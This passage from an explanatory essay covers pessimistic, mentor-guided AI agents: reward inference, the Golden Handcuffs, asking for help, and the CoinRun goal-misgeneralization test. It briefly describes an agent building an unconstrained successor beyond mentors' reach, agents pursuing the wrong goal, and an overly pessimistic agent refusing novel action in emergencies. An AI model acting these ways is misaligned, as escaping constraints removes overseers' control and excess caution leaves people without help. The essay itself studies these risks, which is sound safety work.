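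Both agents receive a reward at every step but are unsure which world-model produces it. The kitchen robot in the earlier examples had to infer its reward from behaviour, which changes how much a mentor can teach it. When the owner tries the dishwasher, the pessimistic agent learns how it turned out from the rewards that follow. A robot that infers rewards sees only that she used the dishwasher, and what it concludes depends on its assumptions about how she plans. The proofs that the agent matches its mentor don't carry over to such a robot, because they require the agent's reward predictions to become accurate.

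The argument about unrefuted hypotheses does carry over. The newspapers-only reward still had a 5 per cent probability, so it was unrefuted, like the ruin model. If the robot collected candidate rewards until they covered more than a fraction β of its posterior, with β at 0.95 or higher, it would include the newspapers-only reward and save the drawing.

A designer who tried this would also have to choose a lower bound for the reward, as with the zero point in Lavaland, because behaviour alone does not determine one. Zero is the lowest possible reward for Cohen and Hutter's agent, and the Golden Handcuffs need real rewards that never fall below a known level.

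### Computation, mentors and lost opportunities

The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple sets of world-models. In his post, Cohen imagines an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. He also worries that approximations could ruin the safety results. An ensemble, for example, may contain no member that represents the danger.

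Safety also depends on the mentors. If a mentor breaks the pans, the agent has a precedent for doing the same. Ebtekar and Cohen add that a mentor who takes over must deal with the results of what the agent and the other mentors have done, so she may have to act safely in a situation she would never have entered. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which no mentor could then stop.

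How often an agent must ask for help depends on what it can carry over from one situation to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that an agent that asks on a vanishing share of its steps can, in general, do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if its mentor always avoids catastrophe. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's theorem, whose bound becomes useless as the prior probability of the true environment approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that asks for help can learn both safely and effectively if it can also transfer knowledge between similar states.

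In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues (2024) ran a more practical test in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin. They let a trained agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations and compared several ways of deciding when it should ask. Asking consistently improved performance, but they say current methods have substantial weaknesses.

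Both idealised agents avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the Golden Handcuffs can stop the agent from ever reaching it. Cohen and Hutter still expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to outperform people at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. Cohen is less confident about the levels of pessimism that would make the agent safe. At those levels, the agent would need more observations before it began to act, and it might never become much better than a human.

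A commenter on his post pointed out that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If a pipe bursts and the only way to save the kitchen is something nobody has done before, a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves it to the owner, which works only if the owner is home and knows what to do.
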